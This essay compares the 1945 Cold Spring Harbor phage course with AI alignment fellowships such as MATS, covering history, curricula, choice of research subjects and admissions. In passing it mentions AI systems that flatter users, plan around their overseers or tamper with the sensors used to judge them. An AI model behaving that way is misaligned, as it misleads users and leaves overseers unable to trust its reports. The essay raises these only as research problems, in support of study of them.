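# Alignment research fellowships and the Cold Spring Harbor phage course: how each builds a research community

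## What the phage course and the alignment fellowships are

The phage course was a summer laboratory course that taught newcomers to work with bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. It ran for three weeks every year from 1945 to 1970 at Cold Spring Harbor, a research station on Long Island, New York. Biologists credit it with helping to found molecular biology. Alignment research fellowships are much newer. They pay newcomers to spend weeks or months, usually under an experienced mentor, researching how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The largest, MATS, began in 2021.

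The founders of the phage course and the alignment fellowships thought their subjects were important and that too few people could work on them. To address this, Cold Spring Harbor offered lessons, while most of the fellowships offer supervised projects.

### Phages and the phage group

A phage attaches to a bacterium and multiplies inside it. About half an hour later, the cell bursts and releases some 200 new phages. Genes also make copies of themselves, and the geneticist Hermann Muller saw the connection in 1922. *101 years ago*, an essay on Muller's insight, reproduces a passage in which he wondered whether phages might be genes that one could "grind" in a mortar and "cook" in a beaker. Most geneticists at the time studied fruit flies, whose genes they could follow only by breeding the flies and inspecting the offspring.

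Phages are too small to see with an ordinary microscope, but they are easy to count. The experimenter dilutes a sample, mixes it with bacteria and spreads the mixture on a dish of nutrient jelly. Overnight the bacteria grow into a cloudy film, except where a phage has landed. There its descendants kill the surrounding cells and leave a clear hole about a millimeter wide, called a plaque. Each plaque comes from one original phage. If a tenth of a milliliter of a sample diluted a million times gives 50 plaques, the undiluted sample held about 50 ÷ (0.1 × 10⁻⁶), or 500 million, phages per milliliter.

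This kind of simplicity appealed to physicists. Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist in Berlin who had taken up biology on the side, published a paper with two colleagues in 1935 on how radiation causes mutations in flies. They treated the gene as a stable molecule that a burst of energy could alter. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger later popularized that model in his book *What Is Life?*. Chisholm (2014), in *Deep Reads*, notes that many of the founders of molecular biology traced their interest to the book. Neither the paper nor the book mentions phages.

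Delbrück came to phages by accident. In 1937 he went to Caltech to learn fruit-fly genetics and found the terminology too hard to follow. In a 1978 Caltech oral history, he recalled missing a seminar by Emory Ellis, a physical chemist, and going to ask what it had been about. Ellis had glass dishes, a sterilizing oven and a phage from Los Angeles sewage. Delbrück thought the plaques would allow simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology", and he gave up fruit-fly research. The two men worked out how to infect a whole culture at once and track the number of phages through one cycle of growth.

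The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson remembered Delbrück's early phage papers as "a little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports" (quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993). Ellis soon had to go back to cancer research, and Delbrück had few colleagues until late 1940, when he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phages in New York. They spent the summer of 1941 experimenting together at Cold Spring Harbor.

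Their best-known work, published in 1943, settled a dispute about bacteria that survive a phage attack. Some biologists thought that contact with the phage made a few bacteria resistant. Others suspected that a few had already mutated by chance. Luria's idea was to grow many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and count the resistant bacteria in each one:

- If contact caused the resistance, the counts should differ only as random samples do, with a variance roughly equal to their mean.
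- If chance mutations caused it, a mutation early in a culture's growth would leave a large family of resistant descendants and a late one would leave few, so the counts should scatter far more widely.

Luria wrote to Delbrück, who produced the full mathematical theory two weeks later. The counts varied widely, and the National Academy of Sciences memoir dates the birth of bacterial genetics to this result. The experiment required little apparatus, but it did require careful counting and a prediction that the results could disprove.

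Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, joined Delbrück and Luria's exchange in 1943. Delbrück described the trio as two enemy aliens and a misfit, because he and Luria were still citizens of countries at war with the United States and Hershey liked to be left alone. The phage group, an informal network with no membership or office, grew around them. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

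### The course of 1945

By 1945 the phage group had methods that worked but hardly anyone to use them. In its annual report for that year, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) explained that it was offering the course because, although phages had aroused some interest among biologists, the number of investigators who knew the techniques was "exceedingly limited". The course was meant to teach students those techniques and recent results, and to stimulate interest in the field. Delbrück organized and taught it. In 1978 he said he thought Luria had pressed for it, arguing that phage research would never become important unless more people joined, but he added that he might be misremembering.

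The course also needed a host, and found one in Milislav Demerec, who directed the laboratory from 1941 to 1960. He was a classical geneticist who had switched from studying fruit flies to studying bacteria and phages. The National Academy of Sciences memoir credits his vision and enterprise with making the course possible. Phage researchers came to his laboratory every summer, so the teachers were already there.

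The first session ran from July 23 to August 11. Students spent half a day at the bench on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and half a day analyzing and discussing their results on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. They all did the same experiments in the same order. According to the announcement, applicants would take a mathematics test for admission and should plan no other work during the three weeks.

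Several students stayed after the course and took up small research projects. Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student from Illinois, tried to culture a newly isolated phage that would not grow under the usual conditions. Two others helped test a compact electron microscope, which turned out to be too small for efficient phage work. So Cold Spring Harbor had an apprenticeship too, but it was optional and came after the lessons.

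### Alignment research

Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of text and then adjust them, often by having people rate their answers, rather than writing out the behavior they want. A system may end up with habits that earn good ratings but that nobody intended. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, the MATS fellow Meg Tong and others, examines one such habit, sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. All five AI assistants tested were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In data on which answers people prefer, answers that matched the user's own views were more likely to be chosen, and people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The ratings were therefore probably part of the cause.

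That is ordinary experimental work, and another team could repeat it. Other alignment research is quite different. MATS takes applications in seven tracks, whose subjects include machine-learning experiments, the mathematics of agency, policy, computer security and biological risk. Researchers who write proofs about idealized agents and those who run experiments on chatbots may both aim to make AI safer, but they share little training with which to judge each other's work.

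For this reason many researchers call alignment preparadigmatic. The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science rests on a paradigm, an achievement from which researchers learn what to work on, how to do it and when a problem counts as solved. Alignment has no such achievement, and its researchers disagree about which problems matter most and which methods can solve them. They also lack an agreed test of success, since a system that behaves well in today's experiments might behave differently once it is more capable or has different opportunities.

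The disagreement makes it hard for a newcomer to decide what to work on. Thomas Larsen, a 2022 fellow, says on MATS's website that without the program he would have kept studying an abstract branch of learning theory because he liked the mathematics, and would have had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important.

The label fits some parts of the field better than others. Experimenters borrow software, statistics and publishing habits from machine learning, and they can often agree on what happened in an experiment, but they agree less on what it implies. Phage researchers in 1945 did not yet understand how a phage copies itself, but they had a plaque count that all of them could trust, and a course could teach it in three weeks.

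### How MATS works

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, started MATS as a trial in the autumn of 2021 to get more people working on alignment theory. According to SERI's December announcement, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, Hubinger mentored every participant. He was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. After six weeks, each participant took an existing piece of research, usually a post from the online Alignment Forum, and wrote a clearer and longer version of it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported the first program with $195,000 and described it as two months of research under a mentor.

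The program grew quickly. For the second round, in the summer of 2022, SERI listed six mentors and promised an academic community in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records just over $1 million in grants. The third round began with six weeks of online training, so the organizers did at one point put common instruction before the projects. MATS is now an independent nonprofit, and MATS (2026) expands its name as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

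Each fellow works full time on a project in a stream, which is one mentor or a team of mentors with its own research subject. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows also get office space in Berkeley or London, housing or money for it, lunches and dinners, a computing budget, and seminars and workshops with outside researchers. A research manager helps each fellow define the project, keep it moving and get past obstacles.

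What the mentor does varies from stream to stream. Dan Valentine, a former fellow now at Anthropic, remembers long discussions of the research and good advice on its direction. He also remembers help getting more models and computing, and introductions to people who became collaborators. A good doctoral supervisor provides the same kinds of help. Fellows mostly learn techniques as their projects require them.

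In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. Its first autumn cohort lasted ten weeks and ended on December 4. The winter cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, and MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn. The summer cohort runs from June 1 to August 20, and applications open on December 17. Fellows can apply for another six to twelve months of funded research.

### The other programs

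Several programs have formed around MATS, and they vary more in form than the word "fellowship" suggests. The seasons given here come from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory dated November 4.

- ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches engineers the programming skills alignment research calls for; its latest session ran from October 5 to November 6, 2026.
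- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people who cannot leave a job or a degree with mentors for part-time, remote projects.
- AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects that their leaders propose, and it scheduled applications for its next teams for November 13 to 29, 2026.
- Pivotal has offered a research fellowship in London with a mentor for each fellow, much as MATS does on a larger scale.
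- Astra is a five-month fellowship at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, for people moving into full-time AI safety work; its last listed cohort began in January 2026, and it is collecting expressions of interest for later ones.
- Among the AI companies, Anthropic has a Fellows Program for outside researchers and a separate Residency, of six weeks to six months, for established technical leaders.

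Of the fellowships, ARENA most resembles the phage course. Its participants follow a set curriculum, which the organizers publish in full. cleverhack describes ARENA as the way into the research programs for people who lack the skills. Someone who attends ARENA and then MATS does roughly what Margaretten did in 1945, taking lessons first and doing a project afterwards, but under two separate organizations and with an application in between.

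### Toolkit, standard of rigor and peer network

Whoever brings a cohort together may supply its members with three things that they would struggle to get alone.

A toolkit is the set of techniques, calculations and software that members of a field can all use. One sign of it is that a researcher can repeat a standard measurement from another group's paper without asking that group for help. Delbrück had a more modest version in mind when he said that the course produced people who could read the phage literature with understanding, even when it did not produce phage researchers. Maloy (2024) argues in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* that hands-on practice at Cold Spring Harbor spread new methods to laboratories around the world, and that published laboratory manuals spread them further.

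A standard of rigor is a shared view of what an experiment must include before colleagues should believe it: which controls, how many repetitions, and which rival explanations to rule out. When a community has such a standard, two members who have not conferred raise the same objection to a weak result, and the person who produced the result accepts the objection as fair. People can share tools without sharing a standard. For example, two alignment researchers may run the same software on the same model and still disagree about whether the output shows deception.

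A peer network consists of people who keep trading unpublished results, materials and criticism after the program has ended. The network exists if they do this across different employers and without an organizer. An alumni mailing list is not evidence either way. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research organization Apollo Research after his time at MATS, explains on the program's website how such ties begin. He says founders have to know and trust each other, and at MATS he could watch other people's work for months without committing to anything. Programs choose which testimonials to publish, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

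The format of a program affects which of these it supplies most easily. In a taught course, everyone repeats the same experiments and the instructor knows roughly how they should come out, so students' mistakes are easy to recognize. In a supervised project, nobody knows the answer beforehand. The fellow practices choosing a question and coping with a confusing result, which set exercises rarely allow. But the fellow learns the tools and standards of only one stream, and fellows in another stream may learn different ones, depending on their mentors.

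| | Phage course, 1945 | MATS | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Ten to twelve weeks, with a possible extension | Four to five weeks |
| Who teaches | Delbrück and two assistants | The mentors of each stream, with a research manager in support | Instructors with a set curriculum |
| What participants do all day | Set experiments one day, calculation and discussion the next | Their own research project, with seminars and workshops around it | Programming exercises |
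| What they leave with | Practice in the basic phage techniques | A piece of research and a mentor who knows their work | Practice in machine-learning engineering |

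## Choosing what everyone will study

The founders of a research program must decide whether participants will all work on one experimental system (the same organism or AI model under the same conditions) or on many. Delbrück had made this choice a year before the first phage course opened. The alignment fellowships mostly leave the choice to their mentors, so a cohort studies dozens of different things.

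### The phage treaty

Until 1944 most phage researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories reported different results, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they had different phages. Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", whose terms appear in the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). Researchers would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and one host they all infect, strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

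The treaty held the host constant and limited the choice of phage to seven, so people could get to know each virus well and still notice when a finding held for only some of them. Seven phages make only 21 pairs, few enough for a small group to try infecting cells with every pair. The group was small; eight people came to the first phage meeting, which Delbrück organized in 1947.

The 1945 course presupposed the treaty. The syllabus in the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) had students sort phages by the antibodies that neutralize them, and then by which resistant bacteria they could still infect. Both exercises work best with a reference set that everyone knows. In the last session, students were to infect bacteria with two kinds of phage at once and see one kind exclude the other. Delbrück had thought this exclusion was a general rule,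 but that summer he began work on an exception. Because he knew how his phages were related, he could recognize that exclusion failed when one phage was a mutant of the other.

So the course spread a consensus that already existed. A student in 1945 could learn to use strain B without hearing any argument about whether it was the right choice.

Joseph Reynolds, one of the two course assistants, did a project that summer that would have been hard without the treaty. Demerec and his colleague Ugo Fano had already cataloged the mutations that make strain B resistant to the T phages and concluded that these mutations occur independently of one another. Reynolds tested this conclusion more severely. He exposed many bacteria to one phage, picked a survivor, exposed its descendants to another phage, and continued until he had a strain with five successive mutations that resisted all seven phages.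 Each mutation matched one that Demerec and Fano had described. The frequencies seemed to match too, except for resistance to T2, which is very rare in the original strain.

Reynolds's second-to-last strain was also useful for identifying phages. It resisted every T phage except T6, so any T phage that killed it had to be T6. If he had worked with a phage and host that nobody else studied, he would have had no published figures to compare with his own, and others would not have had much use for the strain.

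### What fellows study

The fellowships have no such agreement. At MATS, fellows apply to the streams they prefer. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the tracks for winter 2027 and the streams in each.

| Track | What fellows work on | Streams |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Machine-learning experiments on the safety of models | 37 |
| Policy and Governance | Regulation, institutions and technical means of enforcing rules | 12 |
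| Biosecurity | Catastrophic biological risk, from detecting pathogens to testing biological AI models | 9 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | How AI development is likely to unfold | 7 |
| Founding and Field-Building | Starting new organizations and programs | 7 |
| Theory | The mathematics and philosophy of agency and alignment | 6 |
| Systems Security | Protecting the hardware and software that AI runs on | 4 |

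The last column adds up to 82, but there are only 62 different streams, because many belong to more than one track. Four of the six theory streams are also in the Empirical track, as are seven of the nine biosecurity streams. The tracks also change quickly. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a notice for the summer cohort, lists five, including one on the governance of computing power. By the autumn MATS had seven and described two as new.

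The other programs range just as widely. SPAR has listed projects on the strategic importance of middle powers, on guessing a model's output from the radio signals and power use of its chips, and on what conception of "self" models have. Pivotal groups its projects under technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the overlap of AI and biology, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

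Pranjal Garg published an overview of these projects, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, in December 2026. Garg had been applying for research jobs in AI safety and had read a great many mentor pages. The survey takes projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labels each with research themes to find out where the field is placing its bets on new researchers. A mentor who offers a project commits months of work, their own and a newcomer's, to a guess about which questions will matter.

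This kind of count measures what mentors offer, which may differ from what fellows end up doing, and it doesn't measure quality. In an unweighted count, a part-time SPAR project counts for as much as a MATS stream with several full-time fellows. The shares also depend on how one handles overlap. On MATS's own list, the Empirical track has 60 percent of the streams if one counts each stream once, and 45 percent if one counts it again in every track where it appears.

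The lists may also make the field look more scattered than it is. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives one author's estimate that more than 80 percent of full-time AI safety researchers, and most teams in fellowships, do empirical work. This mostly means experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. Many fellows therefore study the same kind of thing, just as everyone in Delbrück's circle studied phages before 1944. But fellows have no equivalent of T1 to T7 and strain B. Two fellows with the same question may use different models, different versions of one model, or the same version with different instructions.

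### The case for one system

Suppose one fellow finds that a lie-detection method works, and another finds that it fails. If they used different models, the disagreement might come from the method, the models or the way each fellow set up the test, and finding out which could take longer than either project. If they used the same model under the same conditions, the second fellow could rerun the first one's experiment and probably find the cause in a few days.

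A shared subject also makes teaching easier. An instructor can write one syllabus and try every exercise beforehand, and can then tell a surprising result from a mistake. Participants can check each other's work without first learning a new setup. By-products such as Reynolds's T6 detector also accumulate.

Alignment researchers have the materials for this. Some developers let anyone download their models, and a downloaded model doesn't change. Researchers also train models, called model organisms, to have a particular flaw, then test whether a method can find it. An agreement to study seven such models built on one common base would be much like the phage treaty.

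### The case against

Delbrück had good reason to expect phages to be informative, because he wanted to know how genes copy themselves and phages also copy themselves. An organizer who picks one AI model today has to assume that it already has whatever properties will matter in later, more capable systems. That's plausible for some problems, such as sycophancy, which shows up in models that anyone can test. But some researchers worry about systems that can plan around their overseers. A small, convenient model may not do this, and a whole cohort could spend twelve weeks finding that out.

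AI models also go out of date. T4 was as good a subject in 1970 as in 1945, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and withdraw old ones. A fellow who starts on the newest model in January and takes a year's extension may finish with careful results about a system that nobody uses anymore. Keeping a frozen copy of the model keeps results comparable, but someone still has to test whether each finding applies to its successor.

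Early agreement on what to study can also hide how difficult other material is to work with. In 1945, Margaretten's awkward phage made plaques only if the nutrient jelly contained salt, and if she had poured the plates a little too thin, it also needed twice the usual amount of broth. In liquid cultures, the best yields came from tubes that had cleared only moderately, although phage workers normally took clearing as a sign of success. She never got far enough to describe the phage in detail. In her report in the Long Island Biological Association's volume, she suggested that the usual laboratory phages were so easy to handle because investigators had probably thrown out the "difficult" ones at an early stage.

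The treaty's seven phages, T1 to T7, all kill the cells they infect. Some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium and pass to its descendants, a condition called lysogeny. Researchers who studied only the treaty's phages would not have come across it. André Lwoff and Antoinette Gutmann demonstrated lysogeny in Paris in 1950, using a different bacterium.

The blind spot did limited damage because biologists outside the treaty were working on other things. A program can have everyone study the same thing without much harm if other programs don't do the same. If a program as large as MATS put all its experimenters on one model, there would be fewer outsiders to notice what that model couldn't show. The phage course did leave a little room for other phages. In the first session, students isolated a new phage from fecal material, which is where Margaretten's phage came from.

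### Easy problems and important ones

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field has already converged to some degree, and on the wrong problems. His December 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He refers readers elsewhere for the arguments for this claim and tries to explain how the situation came about.

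His main explanation is selection, and the fellowships are part of it. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who both enter something like MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on problems like Bob's, even if nobody makes a bad decision.

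Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to begin, so they flinch, return to something easier, and justify the choice later. He thinks training doesn't help much because people need years of technical study to see where to start, and the student clubs the field recruits from mostly supply ordinary undergraduates. He would recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and let them form a community largely separate from the existing one.

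The selection story is plausible, but Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth doesn't count how many real fellows have followed either path. A program could count them by recording which problem each fellow chose at the start, having people outside the program rate each problem's difficulty, and checking two years later who was still working on the same problem.

Delbrück left fruit flies for phages because phages were easier, which fits Wentworth's description of flinching from a hard problem. But the choice turned out well because the hard problem could still be studied in phages. Wentworth grants that easy problems may sometimes be the right ones, so the dispute is about whether the hard part of alignment can be studied in today's models. His best example of something that may not be present in them is sensor tampering. If a system can corrupt the evidence people use to judge it, an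 experimenter can't learn by trial and error, because failures look like successes.

Wentworth anticipates two common replies from researchers on the other side. The first is that solving a simplified problem is still progress. The second is that making near-term systems safe will allow those systems to help with the harder problems later. He treats both as rationalizations. Perhaps they sometimes are, but an argument adopted for comfort can still be correct, and the second reply in particular needs an answer on its merits.

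A year later, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, announced a change of direction at Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally. The team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It would now try to solve problems directly on the path to a good outcome from advanced AI, choose those for which it had a comparative advantage, and measure progress by empirical feedback. The first aim is close to what Wentworth asks for, but the reliance on empirical feedback would trouble him, because feedback is least trustworthy on the problems he considers central. The change matters to fellowships because Nanda and his coauthor Josh Engels each lead a stream at MATS this winter, and fellows learn what counts as a good problem largely from their mentors.

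Some people doubt that alignment needs a paradigm. They think the preparadigmatic label is overrated and that complex engineering projects such as the Apollo program are a better comparison. Kuhn's account rests on historical cases, and its critics want someone to define "paradigm" in a measurable way and test the idea on data since the 1960s. Kuhn also wrote mostly about sciences that aim at discovery, in which people can disagree about what progress means. Alignment researchers broadly agree on the goal, a superintelligent system that is good for humanity, but are confused about how to reach it. Physicists could find concepts such as temperature that obey simple laws, but theories of AI agents will probably be messier, more like biology, with much of the work left to do after researchers understand the broad picture.

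If that is right, the phage treaty is a poor model for the field as a whole. Engineers who build different parts of a spacecraft need agreed specifications and ways to check that the parts fit together, but they don't all need to test the same component. The same critics concede that Kuhn's scheme suits interpretability better than the rest of alignment, because researchers now have capable models to examine. A shared system would probably make most sense in interpretability.

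### The organizer's options

Delbrück had to negotiate the phage treaty with researchers who already worked on phage and were tired of results they couldn't compare. MATS attracts mentors partly by letting them pursue their own research agendas, and a mentor who had to drop one would have little reason to take part. An organizer who wants everyone to study a common system therefore has to persuade the mentors before choosing the fellows.

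The closest equivalent to the treaty is to have all the fellows in a track study the same system. This suits subjects in which people already run similar experiments, and it lets fellows compare results and check each other's work. The 37 streams in MATS's Empirical track are too many and too varied to share one system, but five or six interpretability streams might agree on a base model and a few altered versions, and review the choice every year. The idea barely applies to the Theory and Policy tracks, though a policy track could have every fellow analyze the same statute.

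A shared opening exercise would require less of the mentors. Everyone would reproduce the same known result on the same model, compare numbers, and then go off to separate projects. An exercise as long as the phage course, whose half-days add up to about nine working days, would take 15 percent of a twelve-week fellowship. That is a lot of time for a fellow who wants to finish a paper, but the online training in MATS's third round lasted longer. ARENA's curriculum already contains the material, and *Programs Directory*, a guide on a personal website, recommends working through it even without a place in the program. The exercise would give fellows from different streams at least one experiment that they all understood well enough to criticize. It wouldn't make their later results comparable, and it would be of little use to people working on policy.

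Deliberately supporting varied research makes sense if nobody can tell which line of work will succeed. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in researchers from fields such as biology, law and physics, works on this principle. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a funder's explanation of a grant, lists as highlights Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to study what models represent, Martín Soto's work on decision theory and Gabriel Weil's on making AI companies liable for harm. The funder also thought PIBBSS needed a wider range of donors, because the main funders of technical safety research had moved toward applied work. Shai now leads a stream with Paul Riechers in both the Theory and Empirical tracks of MATS, so the largest program includes at least one of these unusual lines of work.

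Variety of this kind takes planning, because a list based only on who volunteered to mentor will tend to repeat whatever is already popular. Ryan Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, suggests that people who build the field should ask where everyone else is "dropping the ball", and why. Kidd has helped lead MATS and is in a position to act on the answer. An organizer could use a count like Garg's to look for subjects that no program offers, and recruit a mentor for one of them before the next round. The fellows in that stream would have few peers able to check their work, so they would need more help from researchers outside the program.

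## Deciding whom to admit and how many

The phage course took 6 students in 1945 and never more than 18 in any of its first nine years. MATS received more than 2,200 applications for the summer of 2026 and made 126 offers.

### Enrollment at Cold Spring Harbor

The laboratory listed the phage students in its annual reports. Auditors came to the lectures and discussions but did no laboratory work.

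| Year | Students | Auditors | Among those who came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | | Stuart Mudd, professor of bacteriology, University of Pennsylvania |
| 1946 | 12 | | Mark Adams, associate professor of bacteriology, New York University |
| 1947 | 15 | | Leo Szilard, professor of biophysics, University of Chicago |
| 1948 | 14 | 2 | Seymour Benzer, physics department, Purdue University |
| 1949 | 14 | 3 | Norton Zinder, University of Wisconsin |
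| 1950 | 16 | | Marguerite Vogt, geneticist from Germany |
| 1951 | 16 | 3 | Giuseppe Montalenti, University of Naples |
| 1952 | 18 | | Franklin Stahl, University of Rochester |
| 1953 | 14 | | Frank Fenner, Australian National University |

The students add up to 125. If the 17 later courses were about as large as the earlier ones from 1947 on, the total by 1970 was a little under 400.

Limited space and supplies kept the classes small. In 1946 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had its twelve students work in pairs to save materials. The pairing worked well because several students were already highly qualified in bacteriology and could teach their partners. The class did much better than the 1945 class and had time for some more advanced experiments. By 1951 the Long Island Biological Association regretted that it didn't have space for everyone who wanted to do the laboratory work. It did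 accept three auditors, whom the director counted as students when he reported a "capacity enrollment" of nineteen.

The laboratory met the demand by adding courses and kept the phage course about the same size. A course in bacterial genetics began in 1950, with 12 students chosen from "a large number of applicants" (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1950). A course on the cell structure of microorganisms followed in 1952. The new courses reached fewer new people than their enrollment suggests. Six of the 18 phage students in 1952 also took the genetics course, and three of those six took the cell-structure course too (Long Island Biological Association, 1953). The laboratory published the phage course's enrollment but not its number of applicants, so its admission rate cannot be compared with that of MATS.

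The course cost very little to run. In its accounts for 1946, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recorded $330 in income from the summer course and $122.62 in expenses, too little to have covered much of Delbrück's time. Students paid tuition, though a few had partial scholarships. MATS pays its fellows instead. At the winter 2027 rate of $6,400 a month, stipends for 120 people over twelve weeks would come to about $2 million.

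### Who took the phage course

Four of the six students in 1945 had doctorates. One was Mudd, who was also a director of the association that ran the laboratory, and the other three were research associates. The remaining two students were Phyllis Margaretten, the graduate student who later struggled with the difficult phage, and an Icelander on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship.

Physicists soon joined the biologists and chemists. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's list of 1947 students includes Philip Morrison from Cornell's physics department, Richard Roberts from the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism, and Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Benzer came from physics the next year.

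Of the 61 people who had taken the course by 1949, 35 were research workers with doctorates and most of the rest were graduate students (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1949). The course had also trained some laboratory technicians. The balance stayed much the same afterwards. Half of the 1950 class had doctorates, as did most of the 14 students listed for 1953 (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1954). Over the nine years, people came from at least eight foreign countries: Iceland, England, Norway, Israel, Italy, Germany, Denmark and Australia.

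### The admission test

To recruit the first class, the Long Island Biological Association mailed an outline of the course to interested people. Students had to be able to multiply and divide large numbers easily, and to know elementary calculus and the properties of exponential functions. According to the outline, they would be tested on these subjects. The outline listed no biology requirement, which helps explain how a physicist could enroll.

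Students needed the large numbers for dilutions and exponentials for almost everything else, including the experiments in which they infected bacteria with one phage each. Experimenters can't place a single phage on a single bacterium, so they mix the two and the phages land at random. With an average of *m* phages per bacterium, a fraction e⁻ᵐ of the bacteria escape infection and a fraction *m*e⁻ᵐ receive exactly one phage. With one phage for every ten bacteria (*m* = 0.1), about 90 percent of the bacteria escape, 9 percent receive one phage, and 0.5 percent receive more, so about 95 percent of the infected cells have a single phage. With five phages per bacterium, fewer than 1 percent escape and nearly all the infected cells have two or more. The syllabus included both kinds of experiment, and students needed this calculation to know which kind they had performed.

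The calculus came in with the blood serum that students used to inactivate phages. In the simplest case, the serum inactivates a constant fraction of the surviving phages every minute, so the number of survivors falls exponentially. This rule fails once few phages are left. Gunther Stent, who took the course in 1948 with a doctorate and a post in a chemistry department, worked on the problem that same summer. He supposed that antibodies attach to *n* sites on each phage, and that they attach more slowly as the sites fill up. The equation he derived appears in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948):

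ln *P* = −(1/*a*) ln(*Kat*/*nD* + 1)

Here *P* is the fraction of phages that survive to time *t*, *D* is the dilution of the serum, *K* is the reaction rate, and *a* describes how sharply attachment slows. When *a* is close to zero, the equation reduces to the ordinary exponential. With suitable values for *K* and *a*, it fit Stent's measurements on phages T3 and T5 and an earlier experiment on T1.

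Few students needed to go that far. Delbrück knew which calculations the class would do, so the test only had to show beforehand who could do them, not who would make discoveries.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS does have to make a similar guess, because its fellows start research almost immediately. Each stream used to review its own applicants, and the summer 2026 cohort was the first to go through a central review. MATS described and evaluated its admissions process in an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026. The counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

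| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Advanced to choose streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model then removed the roughly one in ten who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested streams for the others.

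Language models also did the scoring that followed, using written rubrics. For the Empirical track, MATS combined the scores like this:

- Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before calculating the composite score, MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose an applicant scores 8 out of 10 for research, 6 for machine-learning engineering, 8 for software engineering, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Their composite is 7.29 if their research experience is directly relevant and 5.69 if it is distant. Mathematics, the only subject on the phage course's test, counts for 7 percent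 of the MATS composite.

The 804 people who advanced then applied to particular streams. Each stream reviewed its applicants, often with a work test or an interview, and ranked the ones it wanted. MATS made offers to the highest-ranked and put another 63 people on a waiting list. A single formula for the whole track was a compromise because streams valued different skills. Interpretability streams gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills.

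Parts of the analysis disagree on two figures, though neither discrepancy affects the general picture. One summary gives about 600 people advancing to choose streams, while the detailed count gives 804. The smaller number may refer only to the Empirical track, which sent 638. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), another part of the analysis, lists 2,210 completed applications, which differs from the other count by seven duplicates.

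MATS made 126 offers for this one cohort, and the phage course taught 125 students in its first nine years. If everyone who received an offer stayed for twelve weeks, the cohort's combined training time would be about four times that of those 125 students. With three cohorts of this size a year, MATS would take a little over a year to train more people than the phage course probably taught in 26 years.

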